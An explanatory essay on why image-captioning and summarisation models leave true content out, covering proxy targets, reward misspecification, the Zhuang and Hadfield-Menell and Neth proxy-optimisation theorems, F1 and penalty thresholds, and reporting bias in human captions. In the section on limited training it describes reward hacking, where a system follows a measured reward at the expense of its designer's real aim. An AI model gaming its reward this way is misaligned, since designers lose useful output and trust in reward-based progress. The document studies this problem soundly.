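# How incomplete training targets and rewards cause AI systems to leave content out

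## What an omission is and how a training target can cause it

In image captioning and text summarisation, an AI system turns an input such as a photograph or a long conversation into a short text. Its developers cannwrite down everything that makes the text good, so they train the system on a stand-in that they can supply or measure, such as captions that people wrote or a score computed by a rule. If this stand-in gives no credit for mentioning some part of the input, the system can learn to leave that part out.

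The caption "mugs and a kettle" contains nothing false when the photograph shows three mugs to the left of a kettle with no lid, but it omits the number of mugs, their position relative to the kettle and the absence of the lid. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed captioning, gives a similar example, "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp". That caption has no errors either, but it omits the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base and the notebook on the table.

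### Omission depends on the purpose

Whether the gaps matter depends on what the caption is for. Someone searching a photo library for kitchen pictures needs only "mugs and a kettle". Someone buying the kettle second-hand needs to know about the lid, and a robot that has to clear away the mugs needs their number and position. An omission is therefore content that was in the input and wanted for the purpose, but is missing from the output.

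*Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts, 2020) gives an example where extra detail does harm. A caption in a match report that mentions a player's ethnicity suggests that the newspaper thought it relevant, while the same caption may suit an article about diversity in athletics. The paper's method gives the captioning system the target image and a set of images sorted into groups, and the caption has to convey which group the target belongs to. The caption "a red square" is complete if the groups differ by colour and shape, but it leaves out the size, which the reader needs if the groups differ by size and shape.

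In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tie the definition of an omission more directly to how captions are used. They listed 69 kinds of information that people or programs might need from ordinary photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. They then wrote multiple-choice questions about each image and measured how many a text-only model could answer from the caption alone.

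Absences are harder to fit into a definition of omission. *AGIC* (2025), another captioning paper, defines omission as a failure to mention relevant elements that are "clearly present in the image", and a missing lid is not present. Every photograph also lacks an endless number of things, so the missing lid is worth mentioning only if it matters for the caption's purpose. The caption can also imply it without stating it. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, counts an event as omitted only if the caption neither mentions it nor allows a reader to infer it. By that standard, a caption that says "an uncovered kettle" would not omit the missing lid.

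### Precision, coverage and hallucination

Suppose the purpose requires five facts about the photograph: there are mugs, there is a kettle, there are three mugs, the mugs are to the left of the kettle, and the kettle has no lid. There is no spoon in the photograph.

| Caption | Statements | Correct | Precision | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mugs and a kettle" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
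| "Three mugs to the left of a kettle, and a spoon" | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| "Two mugs and a kettle" | 3 | 2 | 67% | 33% | 2 of 5 = 40% |

Precision is the share of the output's statements that the input supports. A hallucination is a statement that the input does not support, so the hallucination rate is 100% minus precision. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the wanted content that the output contains. Someone who looks only at the hallucination rate will prefer the first caption, but the second has a higher F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, at 80% versus 57%.

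The third caption gets the count wrong, which is a different failure from leaving it out, though coverage is 40% either way. *NOAH* classes a wrongly described event as a hallucination, not an omission. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, separate the two failures with a "hit rate", the share of wanted facts that the caption addresses, rightly or wrongly. The hit rate is 40% for the first caption and 60% for the third. In their test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the captions gave a number for the object in question in 44.5% of images. That number was right 67.4% of the time, so coverage was 30.0%. Most of the failures were therefore omissions (55.5% of images) rather than miscounts (14.5%).

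The measured hallucination rate also depends on whether repeated mentions of an object are counted. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). Hallucinations made up 14.4% of all its object mentions, but 26.4% when each object was counted only once per caption, because repeated mentions of real objects had lowered the first figure.

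### How a target enters training

Developers want captions to be accurate and useful, but they train a system to match or maximise a stand-in for what they want, called a proxy target. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described both human-written summaries and ROUGE, a score for word overlap, as "rough proxies for what we really care about". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

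The simplest training method is imitation. Developers pair each input with a reference, an example output usually written by a person, and training adjusts the model to make each next word of the reference more probable. If the reference for the kitchen photograph begins with "mugs", training makes "mugs" more probable as the first word and "three" less probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. This happens even if nobody decided that the count was unwanted.

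In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own caption, a scoring procedure gives the caption a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. The reward can come from a formula that compares the caption with a reference, from a reward model trained to predict what people prefer, or from an AI judge, which is a model prompted to score or check another model's output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a reward model and obtained summaries that people preferred to the human references, so training on a learned score can improve on imitation. But if the score depends only on which objects a caption names, "three mugs" and "mugs" get the same reward, and training does not encourage the model to keep the count.

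Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs for the same input, with one output in each pair marked as better, and trains the system to favour that output over the other. For example, the caption "mugs and a kettle" might be marked as better than "mugs, a kettle and a spoon" for an image with no spoon. The mark applies to the whole caption and gives no reason, so the pair is consistent with both "name nothing that is absent" and "name fewer things".

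Developers accept proxies because they are easier to measure or to optimise than the real aim, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, point out. They studied simulated tasks such as traffic control and sorted faulty rewards into three types, which carry over to captions fairly well:

- In *misweighting*, the reward contains the right aims in the wrong proportions. A caption score that subtracts ten points for a wrong object and one for a missing object would be an example.
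- In an *ontological* error, the reward measures a different quantity in place of the intended one, as when word overlap stands in for informativeness.
- In an error of *scope*, the reward covers only part of the domain. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors traffic speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A caption score that checks objects but ignores counts and relations has the same fault.

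### Brevity, inability and the target

A missing "three" does not by itself show that anything went wrong in training, because the user may have wanted a short caption. When Yang and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, for a very short caption instead of a very long one, its score fell from 90.1 to 54.5. It would be odd to call that drop a defect, since the prompt asked for brevity. Length is also a poor guide to content once captions are reasonably full. Across the models they tested, increasing the average caption length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it further to 471 words added only 0.35.

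The model may also be unable to see the content or put it into words. Yang and colleagues suspected this for robot scenes, where longer captions helped less than they did for documents and shopping pages. Their other measurements make that doubtful, at least as the whole explanation. They also had the models answer the questions directly from the images. For every model in their comparison by domain, the gap between answering from the image and answering from the caption was widest for robot scenes, at 13.8 points for GPT-5 and 41.8 for the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A model that could not see the content should do badly from the image too, which would make the gap small. Still, the gap overstates what a model could have written unprompted. The questions were multiple-choice, and recognising "three" in a list of options is easier than mentioning it unprompted. A separate text-only model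 also answered from the captions, and it will have made some mistakes of its own.

Blaming the target takes more evidence than either of these. The following test is a working tool for the cases ahead and not an established standard in the field. An omission counts as caused by the target if:

1. the content is in the input (and the purpose calls for it);
2. the model can produce the content under other conditions, such as in answer to a direct question, under a different prompt, or before the training step under study;
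3. changing the target changes what the model leaves out.

Checking the first part requires someone to look at the photograph. For the second, Liu and colleagues use a measure they call "know but cannot tell", which is the share of questions a model answers correctly even though its own caption missed the fact or got it wrong. For GPT-4o this was 55.2% for questions about counts and 34.7% for those about spatial relations. However, a direct question gives the model a hint. Comparing captions with those of the base model (the model before the training step under study) avoids this problem. Lee gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and versions of it tuned with preference optimisation the same prompt and images. The base model's captions named about half of the object categories that three of the tuned versions missed. This is good evidence that the tuned versions could have named that half, but it doesn't show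 whether they could have named the rest.

The third part is the hardest to satisfy because it requires retraining. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) comes close. As its preference data grew from 600 pairs to 5,200, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.2% to 12.6%, and coverage fell from 48.3% to 40.8%. But the experiment varied the amount of training on one kind of target, not what the target gave credit for.

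In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) changed the content of the target. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the original instructions of COCO, a widely used captioning dataset, 23% of the captions contained a count and 2% contained a negation such as "no lid". When the instructions asked for both, these figures rose to 39% and 52%. The gaps in the reference captions therefore came largely from what the writers thought they were supposed to mention. The team then trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to see whether the effect would carry over to a model. It scored 54.4 on a counting test, compared with 50.7 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest, and the test measured whether the model can count when asked, not whether its captions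 would include more counts.

### Omissions that the reference shares

Suppose the reference for the kitchen photograph is "mugs and a kettle", and the trained system produces exactly that. The output leaves out the number of mugs because the target did, so this is an inherited omission. If the reference is instead "three mugs to the left of a kettle with no lid" and the system still produces "mugs and a kettle", the output lacks content that the reference has. This is an omission measured against the reference.

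The two kinds of omission need different checks. Comparing the output with the fuller reference shows that three of the five facts are missing. Compared with the shorter reference, the same output has 100% coverage, and adding the correct count would lower its precision under a strict comparison. People can find inherited omissions only by going back to the input or to a list of what the purpose requires. These omissions are common in captions because of reporting bias, which is people's habit of not mentioning what is obvious or not in question.

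They also complicate the second part of the test. A model that has seen very few counts in its training captions may never learn to count well, and it will then fail a direct question too. Kamath and colleagues found that models did poorly on several skills seldom used in their training captions. So when the references have lacked something from the start, a model that fails the second part may really lack the ability, and the target may still be the cause.

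An AI judge can in principle catch inherited omissions because it does not need a reference. One set of instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has the judge split a caption into single claims and check each against the image. The judge then writes a checklist of important facts and marks those that the caption lacks. But the checklist becomes part of the target, and it can have gaps too. Kamath and colleagues found that training captions generated by GPT-4 under-represented negation and relations in time, much as human captions do. The *ClaimDiff-RL* instructions also tell the judge not to penalise missing "minor background details", so the judge must decide whether a kettle's lid counts as one.

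## Why optimising an incomplete target removes content

Training on an incomplete target can remove content in two ways. If the output has limited room, content that earns credit displaces content that doesn't. Even with plenty of room, the rule that scores or selects outputs may favour leaving out a true detail because the model's confidence in it is too low or too few people mention it.

### Competition for limited room

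Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of the crowding-out. It works as follows:

1. The world has L attributes that a person cares about. In a caption, these could be the number of facts about objects and the number of facts about relations between them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
2. The person's true utility rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
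3. Resources are limited. Every increase in an attribute has a cost, and the total cost has a ceiling, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
4. The designer gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L.
5. The system changes the world step by step, within the cost ceiling, and pushes the proxy utility towards its highest feasible value.

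Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. To prove this, suppose the final caption still contained a fact about a relation. Removing that fact would free room for another object and raise the proxy utility, so the caption could not have been the final state.

Suppose a caption has room for 10 facts, and its true value is the square root of the number of object facts plus the square root of the number of relation facts. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the reader learns more from the first relation than from the tenth. The reward counts only object facts.

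| Object facts | Relation facts | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The caption starts with four facts of each kind and two free places. Filling those places with objects raises both the reward and the true value. After that, each new object replaces a relation, and the true value falls. At nine objects and one relation, the reward has more than doubled, but the true value is the same as at the start. The best caption has five facts of each kind and a true value of 4.47, but the reward is higher for captions with more objects, so training continues to favour adding them. A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement from 4 to 10.

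### When the loss outweighs the gain

The first theorem does not establish that anyone is worse off. An attribute at its minimum may be a price worth paying, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their second theorem gives conditions under which continued optimisation must do harm:

- For any level of true utility, the set of states that respect the cost ceiling and reach that level is compact. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either break the ceiling or drop below that level. This condition ignores the attributes' lower bounds.
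- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough lower bound, so that things can get very bad before it reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, fully optimising any such proxy will bring true utility to or below any given level, however low. They also prove that if compactness fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the compactness condition. In their example, a recommender system's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy included, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

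*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because optimising an incomplete target over a compact state space can still leave the person better off. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. A system that starts from (2, 2) and maximises x alone ends near (4.25, 0), which raises utility from 4 to about 4.25. Utility rises because y reaches its lower bound before the loss in y outweighs the gain in x.

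Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out every utility function that has a floor. If an empty caption is worth zero and no accurate caption is worth less, true value has a floor and the second theorem does not apply. The theorem therefore does not cover the example with ten facts, even though true value plainly falls in that example.

Neth proposes two conditions that fit such cases better. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest feasible utility keeps some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum at the start and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing would.

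The caption with four facts of each kind satisfies both conditions, since no caption without relations can be worth more than 3.16. Suppose a poor captioning system instead begins with two objects and one relation, worth 2.41. This caption satisfies only Minimal Balance, and the same reward that damaged the better system improves this one to 3.16. Whether an objects-only reward does harm therefore depends partly on how good the captions were before training.

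### How much survives for short outputs and limited training

The loss cannot be arbitrarily large, because a caption with room for ten facts can lose at most the value of its relations. In the example, full optimisation lowers the caption's value by 0.84 from the original 4.00, or 21%. That could still be a serious loss if the reader needed the missing relation.

Limited training also weakens the result. Both papers describe the end point of optimisation but not how quickly training reaches it, and a developer who stops at six objects and four relations has a better caption than at the start. The conclusion about direction still holds. Once the caption has no space left, a reward that counts only objects favours every replacement of a relation with an object, whether or not this improves the caption.

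Even this happens only when space is limited. If the photograph contains only six objects worth mentioning, the reward stops rising once all six are mentioned, and the four relations can stay. Keeping or dropping them makes no difference to the reward.

A system may also follow its reward only in part. Wang and Huang (2026) model this case in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The system has a fixed budget of effort, and a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aim, drives its behaviour. A dimension of quality that the evaluation measures gets a weight of λ times its weight in the reward plus (1 − λ) times its true weight. An unmeasured dimension gets only (1 − λ) times its true weight. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never receive more effort than the designer would want, and generally receive less. This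 is a version of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

In the caption example, suppose the reward credits the square root of the number of objects, which matches their true value. With λ at 0.5, the system chooses eight objects and two relations, for a true value of 4.24. With λ at 0.9, it chooses ten objects and no relations. The reward still gives relations a tenth of their true weight, but at that weight one relation adds less than the tenth object. A system can therefore leave out a kind of content completely even when its reward gives that content some weight.

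Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, but their proof assumes that any effort spent on one dimension is taken away from another. This assumption fits captions with a strict word limit, but it fits poorly when a caption is long and has space to spare. The proof also doesn't give the value of λ for any real captioning system.

### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to avoid the loss. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the system holds the unmentioned attributes at their starting values while it improves the others. In the caption example, relations stay fixed at four, so the caption can only move from four objects to six. Its final value is 4.45, close to the best possible. The system has to preserve things that nobody listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to be hard in practice.

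The other remedy is to change the reward during training. At regular intervals, the designer estimates how much true utility a little more of each attribute would add, relative to the resources it uses, and rewards the attributes that would add the most. In a caption with six objects and four relations, the gain is 0.20 for an object and 0.25 for a relation, so the next reward should count relations. Replacing one object with a relation then gives the ideal caption, with five of each.

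The guarantee of improvement holds only if the system never discards unmentioned content except to gain something that the reward counts, and changes slowly enough for the designer to react. Without the first condition, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. If the designer uses both remedies together and always rewards the most and least valuable attributes at the margin, the process converges on the best feasible state.

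Neth replies that the designer would have to measure every attribute and how much each one adds to true utility. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. This objection is strong for a goal such as social welfare but weaker for captions, because people can count the relations in a few hundred captions between rounds of training, even if they can't do it for every caption during training.

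Neth considers a less demanding policy of stopping when true utility starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell. In the example, the first harmful swap lowers the caption's value from 4.45 to 4.38, and a person comparing the two captions could easily miss the difference.

### Three rules that drop true details

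A longer word limit would stop details from being crowded out, but it would not help with the following three rules, which exclude a detail even when there is room for it.

**A detail that 40% of people mention can disappear completely from a system's captions.** Imitation alone does not cause this, because the usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* uses this property to explain why language models are often well calibrated before later stages of training, meaning that about 40% of the things they give a 40% probability turn out to be the case. If the system drew its captions at random from these probabilities, 40% of them would mention the detail. But developers often have a system output the most likely text instead. If the only choice is whether to mention the detail, the system then omits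 it every time, because omitting it has a 60% probability.

The effect adds up over several details. Suppose 40% of people mention each of five details, independently of the others. People then mention two on average, but the most likely combination is none of them, even though only 8% of people (0.6 to the fifth power) would write such a caption. Differences in wording can cause even a detail that most people mention to be left out. If 30% of people write "three mugs", 30% write "a trio of mugs" and 40% write "mugs", the most likely caption is "mugs", which omits the count that 60% of people gave.

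**A penalty for errors makes a system leave out claims below a certain level of confidence.** Suppose a right claim earns 1 point, a wrong claim loses 3, and saying nothing scores 0. A claim the model holds with 70% confidence is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so a system that maximises its score leaves it out. If the model's confidence is accurate, leaving out 100 such claims removes about 70 true ones and 30 false ones.

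In general, with a penalty of c, a claim is worth making only if its probability is above c / (1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the same scheme for tests of question answering, with the threshold stated in the instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

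The paper is about the opposite problem. Most of the tests it examined give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages models to guess. A claim held with 30% confidence should usually be left out. However, a user who reads "I don't know" can see that something is missing, while a user reading a caption that leaves out a detail may not notice.

If a caption loses 1 point for each true detail it lacks, the confidence threshold for making a claim drops from 75% to 60%. The claim at 70% confidence still has an expected score of −0.2 if the system makes it, but leaving it out now has an expected score of −0.7. Developers who penalise hallucinations when training vision-language models must also decide how much to penalise omissions, if at all.

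**An overlap score credits a detail for being in the reference, whether or not it is true.** F1 equals twice the number of matching items, divided by the number of items in the output plus the number in the reference. Adding an item with probability p of being in the reference adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the fraction only if p is more than half the current F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result that, with accurate probabilities, the best policy includes an item only if its probability is at least half of the best achievable F1.

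If the best achievable F1 score is 0.6, the threshold is 30%. If an image plainly shows that a lid is missing, but only 10% of reference writers mention it, the caption leaves it out. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold is never above 50%, and this rule lets in more details than choosing the likeliest output would. The threshold rises with the best achievable score, so a system that predicts references better will, other things being equal, gain less from including their rarer details. CIDEr, a captioning score that developers have used as a reward, also depends on overlap with references, but uses a different formula.

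The half-F1 rule is exact when the score pools its counts over a very large set of items, but only approximate for a single caption. For a finite set of independent items, the best choice is always the k most probable ones for some number k. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) credits this result to Lewis (1995) and proves that a fixed threshold does almost equally well once the set is large enough. With only a few items, the threshold can select a different set from the best one. Suppose a caption has one item that is certain to be in the reference and another with a 45% chance of being there. Including the second item raises F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 if the counts are pooled over many such captions, but lowers the average F1 from 0.85 to 0.82 if each caption is scored separately.

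Averaging a separate F1 for each item can cause the opposite fault, in which a system includes items that don't belong. Lipton and colleagues used a system to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, and set its thresholds to maximise the average of the terms' F1 scores. The system then applied several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. If a system has no useful evidence about a rare item, this average favours always including it, whereas pooled F1 favours never including it.

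The three rules can disagree about the same photograph. The percentages below are invented, and all four details are true.

| Detail | People who mention it | Model's confidence | Likeliest output | Penalty of 3 | F1, best score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a kettle | 95% | 99% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| There are three mugs | 40% | 90% | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| The mugs are on the left | 35% | 70% | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
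| The kettle has no lid | 10% | 90% | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

Better vision would help the model include the position of the mugs under the penalty, because the model would be more certain of it. It would not help the model include the lid under F1, because that would require different references or a different score.

### Where omission fits among faulty rewards

Omission can result from more than one of the three types of faulty reward that Pan and colleagues distinguish. Penalising errors but not omissions is a misweighting, and using an overlap score is an ontological error. The likeliest-output rule fits none of the types, because it removes content when the system selects its output, which need not involve a reward.

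Under Pan and colleagues' labels, a reward that counts objects and ignores relations would probably be an ontological error, although it looks like an error of scope. In their simulation of a government's response to COVID, the true reward balanced public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy ignored political cost. They class this omission as ontological, though it could also be seen as a misweighting, with the weight on political cost set to zero.

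In the simulation, the proxy had no term for political cost. A larger model learned to impose restrictions earlier than a smaller one. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger model did well on everything the proxy measured. But it restricted people when there was little visible sign of infection, which Pan and colleagues regard as politically costly.

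Optimising five of the nine faulty rewards lowered the true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only error of scope. Nine simulated control tasks are too few to rank the three types of error, and none of them involved writing text. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. A caption score that agrees well with human ratings before training may therefore still reward the loss of content once a system trains on it.

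## Models trained on captions that people wrote

People leave out a lot when they describe a photograph, and this reporting bias passes into the training target. A system that imitates their captions learns to mention such details about as rarely as they did, or never if it always outputs the most likely text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath and colleagues trace the effect of this bias on spatial and temporal relations, counts and negations.

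### Why people leave content out

Their explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow unspoken maxims. Speakers say only what they have evidence for (the maxim of quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation) and avoid being unclear (manner). Each kind of content tends to break at least one of these:

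- *Spatial relations.* "A cat left of a dog" may be accurate, but most people would write "a cat and a dog". The longer version gives more than the reader needs, and it is unclear whose left it means.
- *Counts.* To write "six cats" instead of "a group of cats", the writer has to count them, and readers seldom care about the exact number.
- *Negations.* Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog unless the reader had some reason to expect parrots.
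- *Time.* If a boy is throwing a ball, "afterwards the ball will fall" is too obvious to mention. Less obvious claims about what came before or after go beyond what the picture shows.

A reader's question can change what a writer includes. A writer who knows that someone has just adopted the cat has a reason to say where the cat is. But people who write captions for a dataset usually don't know who will read them or why, so they can rely only on the general maxims.

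The maxims are flexible enough to explain almost any omission after the fact, so the explanation needs checking against real captions.

### How rare the content is

Kamath and colleagues searched the text of four datasets. LAION-2B pairs web images with descriptions from the pages they appear on, and paid annotators wrote COCO's captions. The other two are the training data for LLaVA-1.5, much of which GPT-4 wrote, and for Molmo, an open vision-language model whose developers had people describe images aloud.

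The team searched for keywords: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for spatial relations, the numbers from two to ten for counts, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the team read 100 hits for each kind of content in each collection and multiplied the keyword rate by the share that were genuine. The table gives these estimates as percentages of the texts, with the raw keyword rates in brackets.

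| Collection | Spatial | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
| Molmo | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

For comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions. Colours are also easier to learn from few examples, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, while images captioned "before a game" look nothing like images captioned "before an exam".

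The estimates are probably too low for spatial language and negation as a whole. The keyword list lacks "above", "behind" and "no", so it would miss a phrase like "a kettle with no lid". Kamath and colleagues did, however, sample the data for synonyms they might have missed. An earlier paper by three of the same people, *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), found common spatial prepositions in 0.2% of LAION captions, so the estimates are probably the right order of magnitude.

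### How the models performed

A model might still learn a skill from rare examples. To find out, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks so that a model had to choose the right caption for an image:

- The spatial test has 412 photographs of two household objects, and the model chooses between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of".
- The counting test has 507 images with two to ten objects. Generative models answered with a number instead of choosing a caption, because they did better that way.
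- The negation test has 800 images of single objects with four captions each, of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Only one of the four is true.
- The test of time has 200 images, each with one caption about the moment before an event and one about the moment after.

Most of the models fall into two families. Contrastive models such as CLIP learn to score how well a caption fits an image. They train by picking the right caption for each image from a large batch. Generative models such as LLaVA write text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

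| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 28.4 | 64.1 | 12.3 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
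| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The CLIP models scored close to chance on spatial relations and below chance on negation. Their negation score was roughly 100% minus their score at recognising the same attributes, so they seem to have matched "not red" to red chairs, as if the "not" weren't there. The generative models did better, but the best still got more than a third of the negation items wrong.

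A model could pass all four tests and still write "mugs and a kettle", because they show only what it can do when asked.

### Why more captions of the same kind barely help

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell steeply as models and data grew. Errors on spatial relations and time did not fall, and the error rate on negation stayed at around 87%.

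Counting, the most common of the four in LAION, did improve with scale, but matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The paper's title is a little too strong for counting. The images in the counting test also came from LAION, which the CLIP models had trained on, so their scores may overstate how well they count.

Collecting more web captions does little to help because it adds more of everything in the same proportions. Rarity is also only part of the problem, since 0.1% of two billion captions still provides two million examples of "under" and "left of". *What's "up" with vision-language models?* suggests that CLIP's training does little to reward using them. If a batch of 32,000 captions mentions several kinds of dog, the model has to learn what a Bernese mountain dog looks like to pick the right caption. But the batch will hardly ever contain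 both "a dog under a table" and "a dog on a table", so the model can pick the right caption without using the preposition.

The same paper reports two attempts to fix CLIP. Further training on four million LAION captions with spatial prepositions raised accuracy on the paper's spatial benchmark only from 31.0% to 33.1% (random guessing scores 25%). The team then added a false copy of each caption with the preposition switched to its opposite, so that the model could no longer ignore the preposition. CLIP narrowed the options to the true caption and its false copy but couldn't learn which was right. Larger CLIP models failed in the same way.

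These failures are evidence against a simple version of the data explanation, in which a model only needs to see enough captions with the right words. The models may fail because the captions are ambiguous. "Left" in a web caption sometimes means the viewer's left and sometimes the left of the person in the photograph, so a model cannot learn a consistent rule. The paper suggests that CLIP needs a different design or more detailed supervision. Of the models tested without task-specific training, XVLM did best, and it had learned from captions tied to particular regions of the image.

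Adding captions from other languages did not solve the problem either. Kamath and colleagues tested a CLIP model whose training data included foreign captions translated into English. It did worse than an English-only model of the same size on counting (23.3% against 43.4%), spatial relations and time, and slightly better on negation (15.5% against 11.5%). They conclude that speakers of all languages leave this content out. One model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as both models scored close to chance on spatial relations and time.

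### What changes when annotators get other instructions

If people omit content because nobody has asked for it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues compared four sets of instructions for captioning 100 COCO photographs. Three came from existing datasets: COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection made for Molmo. They wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of content. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. The table shows how many of the 100 captions written under each set of instructions contained each kind of content.

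| Content | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Annotators mentioned counts and positions more often when following the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which ask for both. They rarely mentioned negation or time unless the instructions also asked for them. The images were the same under every set of instructions, so differences between photographs can't explain these results. The difficulty of putting such content into words can't explain them either, because ordinary annotators did it when asked.

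The team's instructions asked for mentions of time, while COCO's told annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. That ban is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise from 2% to 44%, because captions written under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions hardly mentioned time either. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, including the drop in spatial relations from 21 with PixMo's instructions to 14 with the team's own.

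Requiring longer captions is a simpler fix, but it only partly works because people add more of what they already tend to mention. In a follow-up with 50 of the photographs, the team kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words. Ten captions contained a spatial relation and 25 contained a count, about double the earlier rates. None contained a negation or a relation in time.

### Whether the captions cause the failures

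The instruction study makes a good case that captions lack this content because nobody asked the writers for it. It doesn't test whether the gaps in captions cause the models' failures, and the evidence for that is more mixed.

Much of the evidence is correlational. Molmo's training data has nearly three times as many counts as LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo counts much better. But Molmo also does much better on the spatial test, even though its data has less spatial language than LLaVA-1.5's. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo's data also included coordinates of objects in the images, which a keyword search misses. Reporting bias in the captions also can't explain why two sizes of the same model, LLaVA-1.5, have spatial scores 24 points apart.

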